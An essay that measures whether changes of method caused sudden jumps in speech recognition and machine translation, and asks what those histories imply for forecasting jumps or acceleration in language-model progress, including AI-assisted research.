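Moving deep networks to graphics processors, or GPUs, made training 5 to 15 times as fast at first, and more than 35 times as fast by 2012. Manufacturers had designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires the same calculation for many points at once. Most of the computing time in a neural network goes to multiplying large tables of numbers, which also repeats the same calculation many times. At the 2012 speed, a year-long training run would take about ten days, so researchers could test an idea, correct it and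 try again several times within one project.

GPUs were necessary for the change of method in speech recognition, but they don't explain all the improvement. Microsoft gained six points in 2011 by adding layers. That gain came mainly from the design, since the deeper network had about as many parameters as the shallow one and so needed roughly the same compute for each pass through the data.

After 2012, faster chips accounted for a smaller share of the growth in compute. Thompson and colleagues attribute most of the growth to developers running more processors for longer. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days, while a leading image system of 2019 used about 1,000 of Google's own AI chips for six days. The Transformer made better use of chips like these than recurrent networks, which can't process the words of a sentence in parallel. FLOP counts don't capture this advantage, because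 two training runs with the same number of operations can take very different amounts of time.

Statistical translation was limited more by memory than by arithmetic, because counting word sequences takes little computation but the counts can fill enormous amounts of memory. Google had handled this with many machines and the cruder estimates of Stupid Backoff. KenLM, free software by Kenneth Heafield, made large language models possible on much more modest hardware. In 2013, Heafield and colleagues at Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon added a way to build the models by sorting the counts on disk, so they didn't all have to fit in memory. A single machine with 140 gigabytes of memory built a model from 126 billion words in 2.8 days, using the more accurate standard estimates.

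With this model, the academic group won at WMT in 2013. Across three language pairs, its translations scored 0.8 BLEU higher than those of systems restricted to the supplied training data. On a smaller collection of text, KenLM needed 7.7% of the memory and 14% of the time of SRILM, a widely used older program. Both programs estimate the same kind of probabilities, so a count of arithmetic operations would reflect little of this improvement. The gain came from software that let the group use far more text on the machine it had.

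## Did new methods cause sudden jumps?

Neural systems took over the WMT translation contests within about two years, and speech laboratories switched to deep networks almost as quickly. Scores did not necessarily jump at that point, because a new method can win by a small margin, and the old one might have reached the same score a year or two later. For both tasks, the answer depends heavily on how one estimates where the older trend was heading.

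### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) collects cases in which a technology may have leapt ahead of its trend, such as the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. It measures each leap in years:

jump = (new score − last score) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last score

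If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new machine that reaches 800 has added 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. The subtraction matters when a field has been idle. The jump is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. Sparse or noisy data can produce a big number by chance, so a researcher also judges whether each jump clearly departs from an established trend. If it does, the group calls it robust.

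AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. That rate is not typical, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. About fifty other suggested trends remained unexamined or unfinished (AI Impacts, 2019). The study did not cover speech recognition or machine translation. Its only AI trends were image recognition and computer chess, and neither had a jump of ten years.

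The results also differ by what a trend measures. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they contain 73 jumps. Six track roughly how well a product does its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, and they contain only two jumps, neither of them large. Word error rate and BLEU are closer to the second kind of measure, so one might expect fewer jumps in them, although six trends are a small sample.

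The nearest precedent is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in labelling pictures. It got 16.4% of images wrong, while no team in the previous two years had got below 25%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, wrote in an email reproduced by Grace that the whole field was "stunned". Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the result only three years ahead of the previous trend using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. The group prefers the last two scales because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. None of the three figures is precise, because the trend is based on just two earlier contests.

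### Translation in 2016

On the English–German test from 2013, the best score rose from 22.0 BLEU in 2015 to 24.7 in 2016, when Edinburgh built its winning neural system. How many years of progress that represents depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Gain in BLEU | Earlier rate per year | Years of progress | Minus time passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system of 2015, at the 2013–15 rate | 2.7 | 0.85 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
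| Phrase-based system of 2016, at the 2013–16 rate | 3.2 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Phrase-based system of 2015, at the 2013–15 rate | 3.9 | 0.25 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

In the first row, neural translation arrived about two years ahead of the trend, which is well within the usual variation. In the last row, it was a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition. But the last row's estimate is unreliable because it divides by the average of only two yearly changes in the phrase-based score, a rise of 0.6 in 2014 and a fall of 0.1 in 2015. Adding one more year of data raises that average from 0.25 to 0.4 and nearly halves the jump.

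The best earlier system is the right baseline for judging whether progress was sudden, because anyone who wanted a good German translation in 2015 could have used the syntax-based system, which was already ahead of the phrase-based one. The eight-year figure instead measures how long developers of phrase-based systems would have needed to catch up at their own pace.

English to German was also an unusually good case for the neural method. Sennrich gives BLEU scores for eight translation directions on the 2016 test. Edinburgh's neural system beat the best entry labelled as phrase-based by 5.8 points from English to German and by 3.5 from German to English. Its lead was between 0.4 and 2.2 points in both directions for Czech and Russian, and from English to Romanian. From Romanian to English it was 1.3 points behind. BLEU favours phrase-based systems, so these gaps probably understate the improvement,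 but the Czech or Russian results alone would show little sign of a jump.

The German result also came from several ideas. On the 2016 test, a single Edinburgh network scored 31.6, only one point above the university's syntax-based system. Averaging the predictions of four versions of the network, saved at different stages of one training run, raised the score to 33.1, and the final entry reached 34.2. The network also depended on word pieces and back-translation, both of which Sennrich dates to 2015. WMT takes place once a year, so all of a group's progress since the last contest appears as one step. With monthly scores, the same progress would have looked more gradual.

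### Switchboard after 2011

For speech, a share of the errors is a fairer unit than percentage points. On a scale of halvings, the calculation becomes

years of progress = log₂(earlier WER / later WER) / halvings per year

On the Switchboard calls from 2000, the lowest error rate listed for a statistical system fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 17.1% by about 2010. At that rate, 0.017 halvings a year, halving the errors would take 57 years. Almost any improvement looks like a sudden jump compared with a trend that slow.

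A faster rate is also defensible. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* gives IBM's winning error rate in the 2004 government evaluation as 15.2%. Treating those calls as equal in difficulty to the earlier ones, the rate from 2000 to 2004 was 0.086 halvings a year. Microsoft's deep network of 2011, with its 16.1%, then looks like this:

| Microsoft's 16.1% compared with | Errors removed | Years of progress at the 2000–2010 rate | Years of progress at the 2000–2004 rate |
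|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Gaussian mixtures, same 309 hours of training data (23.6%) | 32% | 32 | 6 |
| Best listed Gaussian mixtures, 2,000 hours (17.1%) | 6% | 5 | 1 |

The same event counts as anything from 1 to 32 years of progress, depending on the comparison. The large figures come from comparing systems trained on equal amounts of data, which is a fair test of the method. The gain is similar against a better-tuned baseline. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists an error rate of 18.6% on these calls for a Gaussian-mixture system and 12.6% for the same group's deep network, again about a third fewer errors. But researchers in 2011 could train on more than 309 hours of data, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the field's best score improved.

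The best error rate may not have fallen at all, because Microsoft's network was probably not the most accurate recogniser anyone had built. The 2004 calls seem to have been harder than the Switchboard ones. According to *WER are we*, a public list of published error rates, IBM's 2017 system had a WER of 7.7% on the 2004 calls and 5.5% on the Switchboard calls from 2000. If the 2004 calls were also harder for IBM's 2004 system, it would have scored below its 15.2% on Switchboard and beaten Microsoft's network by a clear margin. The network impressed people because it was a much simpler recogniser that processed each recording only once.

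Telephone speech had also become less popular as a research task in between. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) describes it as a task for government-sponsored research about a decade earlier, before deep learning took over. NIST's evaluations moved to meetings after 2004. With less reason to compete on telephone calls, laboratories published few record scores on them, so the flat line before 2011 may partly reflect a lack of published results. AI Impacts subtracts the idle years in situations like this.

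The 2004 calls allow a check that avoids the gap. IBM had a WER of 15.2% on them in 2004 and 7.7% in 2017, which is almost one halving in 13 years, or 0.075 halvings a year. This is slightly slower than the estimate for 2000 to 2004. A reader could not tell from these two scores alone that the method had changed between them.

Progress did speed up after 2011. *WER are we* lists record Switchboard error rates of 11.5% in 2013 and 10.4% in 2014, and IBM reached 8.0% in 2015. From 2011 to 2015 the error rate fell by 0.25 halvings a year, about 14 times the rate of the 2000s and three times that of 2000 to 2004. If the slow trend since 2000 is the baseline, AI Impacts' formula gives a jump of 18 years for the 2013 score, but this result is not robust because a handful of scores in eleven years barely establish a trend.

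Within those years the gains were piecemeal. IBM's 2015 paper breaks down the improvement on the company's previous best error rate of 10.4%. Better acoustic networks, trained on much more speech, lowered the rate to 9.3%. A larger n-gram language model, built by the older method of counting words, lowered it to 8.8% with help from a wider search. Two more language models, one of them neural, lowered it to 8.0%. The same paper lists error rates from 12.6% to 15.0% for other laboratories' deep networks, so results varied more between laboratories than between years.

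### The change from rules to statistics

AI Impacts' formula requires an earlier rate of progress, which neither field has for the first change of method. In speech recognition, the closest thing to a test is a comparison of two Carnegie Mellon systems, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Dragon, the statistical system, came two years later and got fewer sentences wrong (51% against 69%), but two scores can't show how well the older approach would have done with two more years of work. Later systems were tested on different grammars, speakers and vocabularies. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* describes this period through ideas and demonstrations, and there was no common yearly score that could have shown a jump.

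The two direct comparisons of statistical and rule-based translation gave different results. In ARPA's 1993 evaluation, IBM's statistical Candide was a little more fluent than the rule-based Systran and a little less faithful to the original. In 2005, Google's statistical system led Systran by 40 BLEU points on Arabic. That lead can't be converted into years of progress, because no yearly rate of improvement is available for rule-based systems, Systran had not tuned its output to BLEU, and the gap could have grown over the twelve years since 1993.

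Human judgements are more informative. People rated Candide and Systran about equal overall in 1993, and in 2016 human judges still ranked PROMT's rule-based system first for translation from English to Russian. So the switch to statistical methods probably improved translation gradually, as training text and computing power grew over a decade or more. This inference rests on two comparisons made 23 years apart, so a sudden improvement in some language pair around 2000 could easily have been missed.

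### How long the new methods had been around

None of the methods that became dominant was new at the time. In speech, researchers had neural hybrids by about 1990, some twenty years before deep networks took over. Seide and colleagues mention that the kind of network that finally succeeded had cut errors by 16% on an earlier task before they used it to cut errors by a third on telephone calls.

In translation the history is longer and has more false starts:

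- 1987: an early encoder-decoder network translates with a tiny vocabulary.
- 1997: other researchers try the encoder-decoder design again.
- 2006: Holger Schwenk and colleagues put a neural language model inside a statistical translator.
- 2013: Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom present a purely neural translator.
- 2014: Jacob Devlin and colleagues return to the idea of neural models inside a statistical system, and win a best-paper award.
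- 2015: the University of Montréal's neural system is competitive at WMT.
- 2016: Edinburgh's neural system wins most of its contests, and Google switches.

Saphra and colleagues think the research establishment changed its mind about neural networks with the 2014 award, eight years after Schwenk's idea became available. They attribute the timing to graphics processors.

The long history of neural networks is a clearer warning in hindsight than it was at the time, because the ideas that failed had long histories too. Researchers spent years building grammar and meaning into statistical translation, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that little of that work lasted. In 2010, a list of promising alternatives to phrase tables would have included neural networks, but probably not at the top.

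Scores from the year before neural systems took over could also mislead. On the 2013 test, Montréal's 2015 neural system scored 18.9 BLEU, 3.1 points below the best statistical system. A year later, Edinburgh's neural system scored 2.6 points above the best statistical one. How quickly neural systems had got that close was more informative in 2015 than the gap itself. Purely neural translators had existed for about two years, while the statistical systems had been refined for more than a decade. But this series has only one neural score before 2016, which isn't enough to show a rate of improvement.

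### Whether the old method slowed down first

In speech, one can argue that the old method showed signs of exhaustion before it was overtaken. *Deep Speech* lists a 2013 Gaussian-mixture system with an error rate of 25.8% on the full 2000 test, including the CallHome calls. Cambridge had already reached 25.4% in 2000. The 2013 system used a simpler procedure than an evaluation entry would, so the method had made some progress in those thirteen years, but it had clearly stopped producing easy gains.

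In translation, by contrast, statistical systems were improving faster just before a new method overtook them. The best score overall rose by 0.6 points in 2014 and 1.1 in 2015. Edinburgh's phrase-based system improved by only 0.4 points a year, but the syntax-based system gained 1.8 points in 2015, its best year in the series. Saphra and colleagues describe the growth of statistical translation before it was overtaken as "seemingly unbeatable".

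Forecasters can't tell from a plateau when a new method will arrive, either. Error rates for Gaussian mixture systems on Switchboard stayed flat for most of a decade. Sometimes progress appears to stall because the test has little room left to measure improvement. After CAPIO reached 5.0% in December 2017, the Switchboard record in *WER are we* fell only to 4.9% by April 2020, and Faria and colleagues give 4.3% as the best published result in 2022. They also showed that mistakes in the reference transcripts accounted for a large part of the remaining measured errors, so a forecaster would have been wrong to take that plateau as a sign that another method was about to take over.

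### The plateaus forecast in 2012

Two researchers did draw conclusions from slowing progress, but their timing was poor. Roger Moore, who had earlier extrapolated the effect of training data, argued in 2012 that error rates for conversational speech were approaching a floor of 20% to 50%. In the same year the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that for most language and vision tasks, the best software tends to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Katja Grace, later a primary author of AI Impacts' study, recorded both opinions in the 2013 survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*.

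Both Microsoft's deep network and the best Gaussian mixtures had already beaten Moore's lower limit on Switchboard, with WERs below 20%. On the full 2000 test, which includes the harder CallHome calls, a deep network reached 18.4% in 2013. By 2017 the best systems had WERs of about 8% on NIST's calls from 2002, 2003 and 2004. Moore's forecast was less wrong about other kinds of conversation. In the 2020 CHiME-6 challenge, which used distant microphones at dinner parties, the best system listed in *WER are we* still had a WER of 30.5%.

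Davis gave the reasoning in an email that Grace quotes. A trivial method handles part of a task. For example, assuming that a pronoun refers to the nearest candidate is right about 75% or 80% of the time. Moderate effort adds a notable improvement, and a great deal of data and statistical tuning adds a bit more. After that, researchers can only do more tuning, with smaller and smaller gains. Davis remembered a translation researcher whose system had beaten the competition by 37 BLEU points to 35. The margin hadn't seemed impressive, but a colleague explained that two points were very hard to gain.

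Davis described statistical translation quite well. At the rate phrase-based systems were improving, Edinburgh would have needed five years to gain two points. But Davis was wrong to expect later methods to improve at the same rate. Davis did allow for surprises, citing Geoffrey Hinton's then-recent success in image recognition as one, but gave no estimate of how often to expect them.

Grace's data could not settle whether new methods caused sudden jumps, because it ended before they took over either field. The speech results came from a 2009 NIST chart, and the translation results compared systems from 2008 and 2009. Grace concluded that machine learning was making steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy, but warned that progress that slows on one scale always accelerates on another. Measured in halvings of the error rate, speech recognition was then in its fastest years of progress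 on the Switchboard test. Grace also concluded, from all six fields in the survey, that improvement tends to be incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years. That conclusion has held up better than the finding of plateaus, at least for translation.

People inside the field also misjudged what progress would require. In 2015 IBM's speech group extrapolated from past trends and expected systems to reach human accuracy on Switchboard within ten years. It took about two years to match the human error rate that Saon and colleagues later measured, although in 2021 systems had still not reached the 4% that the group had in mind in 2015. The group also thought that reaching human accuracy would most likely take several orders of magnitude more training data, but the acoustic models of IBM's 2017 system were trained on the same three collections of telephone calls as those of 2015.

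Earlier forecasters had been too optimistic. In 1976 Raj Reddy predicted that a system costing $20,000 would recognize connected speech within ten years, but *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* reports that it took longer.

### Was progress continuous?

Saphra and colleagues say that a new method can cause abrupt improvements by opening up new orders of scale and even changing how fast performance rises with scale. Their main example is neural translation, and the speed of its takeover supports them. Within a few years, the leading systems, the research topics and Google's product had all changed, and work on statistical translation had faded.

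The yearly scores changed less dramatically than the methods. Extending the best English–German score from 2015 at its recent rate of 0.85 points a year would have predicted 22.9 for 2016 and 23.7 for 2017. The actual scores were 24.7 and 26.0. Both gaps equal less than three years of progress at the earlier rate. A research field can replace its methods completely while the quality of its output stays close to the trend, because researchers switch as soon as another method is better and improving faster, even if its lead is small.

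Saphra and colleagues' claim is partly about the rate of progress, and speech recognition supports that part better than machine translation does. AI Impacts found something similar in land speed records, which rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year until shortly after the first jet-propelled car and by 164 a year afterwards. Those records contain four jumps equal to ten years of progress if the history is divided into several trends, but none if it is treated as a single straight line.

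A change of slope can make a forecast as wrong as a jump can, though it takes longer. Extending the trend between the 2000 and 2010 Switchboard scores gives an error rate of about 16% for 2015, twice what IBM achieved. Extending the faster trend from 2000 to 2004 gives 7.9%, almost exactly IBM's result. The match is partly luck, since the 2004 score came from different calls, but it means that the progress of the 2010s most surprised people who had taken the slow years before it as normal.

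## Do these histories predict sudden jumps in language models?

Applying these histories to language models means arguing by analogy, with three premises:

1. Speech recognition and machine translation resemble language modelling closely enough for progress to follow a similar course.
2. Changes of method altered the rate of progress in both fields.
3. Researchers will find similar changes of method for language models.

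If all three premises are true, the rate of progress in language models should change again. That is a weaker conclusion than that there will be a sudden jump. The evidence for the second premise is also mixed, since the switch to neural networks clearly sped up progress in speech recognition but left translation scores close to their old trend.

### What the tasks have in common

The case for a close resemblance starts with training data and methods. Google trained its 2007 language model on two trillion words, which Saphra and colleagues call comparable to the training data of large language models in 2023. Neural translators and language models both learn to predict the next word. In both fields, developers then adjust the system to raise some measure of quality. Och's 2003 method used BLEU for translation, and developers of language models often use the preferences of human raters.

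In both fields, people who give one overall rating tend to favour fluent text over accurate text, and systems trained on those ratings learn to do the same. Translation researchers were already worried about this in 2011.

The learning curves for translation and language models also look alike. Saphra and colleagues compare translation, which improves by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data, with a chart by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in which a language model's loss follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling multiplies the loss by the same factor, which is hard to distinguish from a constant gain over a few doublings. For example, if the factor were 0.93, a loss of 4.00 would fall by 0.28, then 0.26, then 0.24.

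Similar curves are weak evidence that speech recognition and machine translation have a special relationship with language models, because image recognition has similar curves too. The curves also describe progress under a single method, while the analogy is about what happens when the method changes.

### How many separate cases there are

Today's language models are built on attention and the Transformer, which both came out of translation research. Translation's shift to neural methods is therefore part of the history of language models, and a forecaster who counts it that way can't also cite it as an independent precedent.

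Speech recognition and translation aren't independent of each other either:

| Change of method | Speech recognition | Machine translation | Link between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistics | 1970s to 1990s | 1990s to 2000s | IBM researchers who worked on both |
| Statistics to neural networks | From about 2012 | From about 2014 | Graphics processors |
| Dedicated networks to large language models | 2020s | 2020s | The same kind of model |

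The table has six changes of method but nothing like six independent observations. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent cases. Nobody can measure ρ here, but if it were 0.5, the six changes would be worth 1.7 cases. The change from rules to statistics has the least to do with neural networks, so it would be the most useful precedent, but it is also the one without a continuous series of scores.

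### Whether similar changes remain to be found

Saphra and colleagues attribute the neural takeover largely to a change in hardware. For decades, transistors needed less power as they shrank, so chipmakers could keep making each processor faster. When that stopped, they turned to parallel chips such as graphics processors, which happened to suit neural networks. Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery", meaning that a method can win because it fits the available hardware. Chipmakers are now approaching the limits of miniaturisation, so another change in hardware could favour ideas that do badly today. This is a reason to expect more changes of method, but we can't use it to predict when they will come or how large they will be.

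The record since 2017 gives less reason to expect another design advance as large as the Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later improvements to its design, the compute needed rose by a factor of only 1.33. But methods can also change without a new network design. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models were still Transformers, but developers trained them with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and learns from whether it succeeded.

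### One narrow task against many abilities

A speech recogniser only transcribes speech, and word error rate measures that fairly directly. General language models write software, prove theorems and give advice, so a single score for them depends on how the test results are combined. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. But Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that on software engineering alone, Astra had 164 and Fable 5.1 had 167.

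Averaging can also hide jumps. If ten abilities each jump by 50 points, one each year for ten years, their average rises by a steady 5 points a year. The average jumps only when many abilities improve together, which is more likely now that a single model does all the tasks than when each task had its own system.

Tests of speech recognition and translation also leave less room for improvement at the top of the scale than tests of language models can. A recogniser's WER can't fall below zero, and errors in the reference transcripts keep the measured rate above that. Translation scores mean little once raters disagree about which version is better. Language models can also reach the top score on a test, but its makers can move on to problems that no human has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026.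 Language models could therefore show a large jump well beyond human ability, which a transcription test couldn't measure.

### Faster growth in spending

The compute used to train notable language models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or tenfold every 20 months or so, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. With constant spending on hardware that doubled in performance every two years, a tenfold increase would have taken more than six and a half years.

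Statistical translation went through a brief version of this. Researchers in the mid-2000s noticed that they were using far less computing power than was available, and Google quickly closed the gap. Saphra and colleagues explain that each further doubling of the data then meant buying twice the hardware or waiting for its capacity to double. Well-funded groups looked elsewhere for quicker gains.

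Language model developers have been able to spend more instead of waiting, partly because their revenue has grown so fast. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 for which he had data. Spending growth on this scale can speed up progress without any new method, and progress could slow again when spending stops growing. The speech and translation records are little help in predicting either change.

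### AI systems that do part of the research

Older speech recognisers and translators helped build their successors by labelling recordings and producing training text. Language models now do much more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

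IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of automation. The grader classed no work as done entirely by Claude. The 26% is therefore one Claude model's judgement of another's contribution, and it doesn't measure the effect on the speed of research.

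METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks trying to estimate that effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

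If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the calculation. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
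2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × experimental compute). With no extra compute, labour must then grow by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12, which fits this result. But the result depends heavily on the share of progress that better methods originally supplied. If that share was half, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast for overall progress to run at 1.4 times its old pace, and the second step would give a factor of only about 3.

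Better language models may speed up research on language models, a feedback effect that was weak in speech recognition. A forecaster relying on these histories could therefore expect too little acceleration. This feedback would mostly make the trend steeper, though, and wouldn't by itself cause a sudden jump.

### Comparing the pace

The lowest word error rate on Switchboard calls fell from 43% in 1995 to 5.1% in 2017, level with IBM's best human transcriber. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The first change took 22 years and the second took 14 months, but the two tests differ too much for the ratio of those times to be meaningful.

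The first difference is the starting score. Epoch AI added Tier 4 to FrontierMath because models were getting too good at the three easier tiers, so it intended first scores to be low. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that when Tier 4 came out, all models in all their attempts had solved only three of its 50 problems. Speech recognisers, by contrast, already got more than half the words right on Switchboard in 1995.

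FrontierMath also gives a model one point for a correct final answer and nothing for a solution that is nearly right. Switchboard would have looked very different under such a rule. Suppose a recogniser got credit only for perfect 20-word sentences and its errors fell at random:

| Year | Best WER on the 2000 Switchboard calls | Sentences with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19.3% | 1% |
| 2011 | 16.1% | 3% |
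| 2017 | 5.1% | 35% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 42% |

On this scale, speech recognition seems to make no progress for a decade and then improve rapidly. Scoring only final answers hides early progress, so models may have been improving steadily at research mathematics long before July 2025.

The 5% and the 97.6% also come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If all 19 flawed problems had wrong official answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists only 43 problems, two of them public, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of the 41 private ones.

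Models may also run programs and use up to a million tokens on each problem, so a higher score can come partly from more computation during the test. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but that access can't explain most of the rise, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%.

Even with these allowances, 14 months is very fast. Epoch AI had once written that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. A fairer comparison with speech recognition would track mathematical ability across a series of tests, from school problems upwards. That series isn't over, since Astra solved only two of the 68 open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

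### Gains that small experiments miss

Researchers usually try a new method on small models first. This works well if the method's compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale. Saphra and colleagues encourage small laboratories by claiming that efficiency gains usually carry over to larger scales. However, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this gain to about 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 2023 levels.

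Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP. Such a gain is easy to mistake for luck or better tuning. If it then grew as fast as the Transformer's, by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach

1.2 × 2.4³ ≈ 17

at 10²³ FLOP. A method whose gain stayed at 1.2 would look the same in the small test. Years of small, smooth improvements in small experiments are therefore weak evidence against a large jump at the frontier.

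Whether such a gain arrives suddenly depends on when someone finds the method. Researchers found the Transformer when training runs were fairly small, so much of its advantage appeared gradually as compute grew. Had they found it only in 2023, the whole 352-fold gain would have been available at once. Even that isn't enormous in years of progress. It equals about six years if the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and two and a half years if it falls tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's essay suggests. Both are below the ten years that AI Impacts calls a moderate jump. (The existing trend already includes the Transformer's gain, which makes the jump look smaller.)

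Developers can also predict some of these gains by training the old and new methods at several sizes and checking whether the gap between them grows with size. A gain that developers had followed for months could still look like a jump to people outside the laboratory, who may see only the final model.

### Has the trend already changed?

Language model progress seems to have sped up already, though the causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the change to April 2024, before reasoning models appeared, and estimates a 90% acceleration, so those models may not be the whole explanation. It also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, a measure of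 how long people need for the tasks that models can complete. Three of the four measures of progress that Epoch AI compared had sped up. A one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep fitted those three best, but several other curves fitted well too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the released models alone are consistent with a single step in 2026, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no other change in the rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

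### How much two cases can tell a forecaster

The speech and translation records are good evidence that a long, steady trend can change when the method changes. They justify giving some probability to faster progress even when the recent trend looks smooth, but they are much less useful for deciding how high that probability should be.

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that a change of method brings a jump of at least ten years of progress, and starts by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k jumps in n independent cases, the estimate is

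(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The neural takeovers of speech and translation give very different answers depending on the baseline:

| How the cases are counted | Jumps | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cases, each compared with the best earlier system | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1–71% |
| The same, but treated as one case because they are related | 0 of 1 | 33% | 1–84% |
| Speech in 2013 compared with the slow trend after 2000 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 9–91% |
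| Both compared with a weaker version of the old method | 2 of 2 | 75% | 29–99% |

The range covers most of the scale even in the first row, which uses the most sensible baseline. The cases also aren't a random sample. People study speech and translation partly because new methods succeeded there, so tasks where researchers tried neural networks and gained little are probably missing.

The forecaster also needs the chance that a change of method happens. Each field changed methods three times in about 70 years. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one change in the next ten years would be 35%, with a 95% range of 8% to 71%. Multiplying 35% by the 25% in the table's first row gives a 9% chance of a jump within ten years, and using the 75% in the last row gives 26%. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because far more people and computers are now devoted to language models than ever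 were to speech or translation, and AI systems now do some of the work too.
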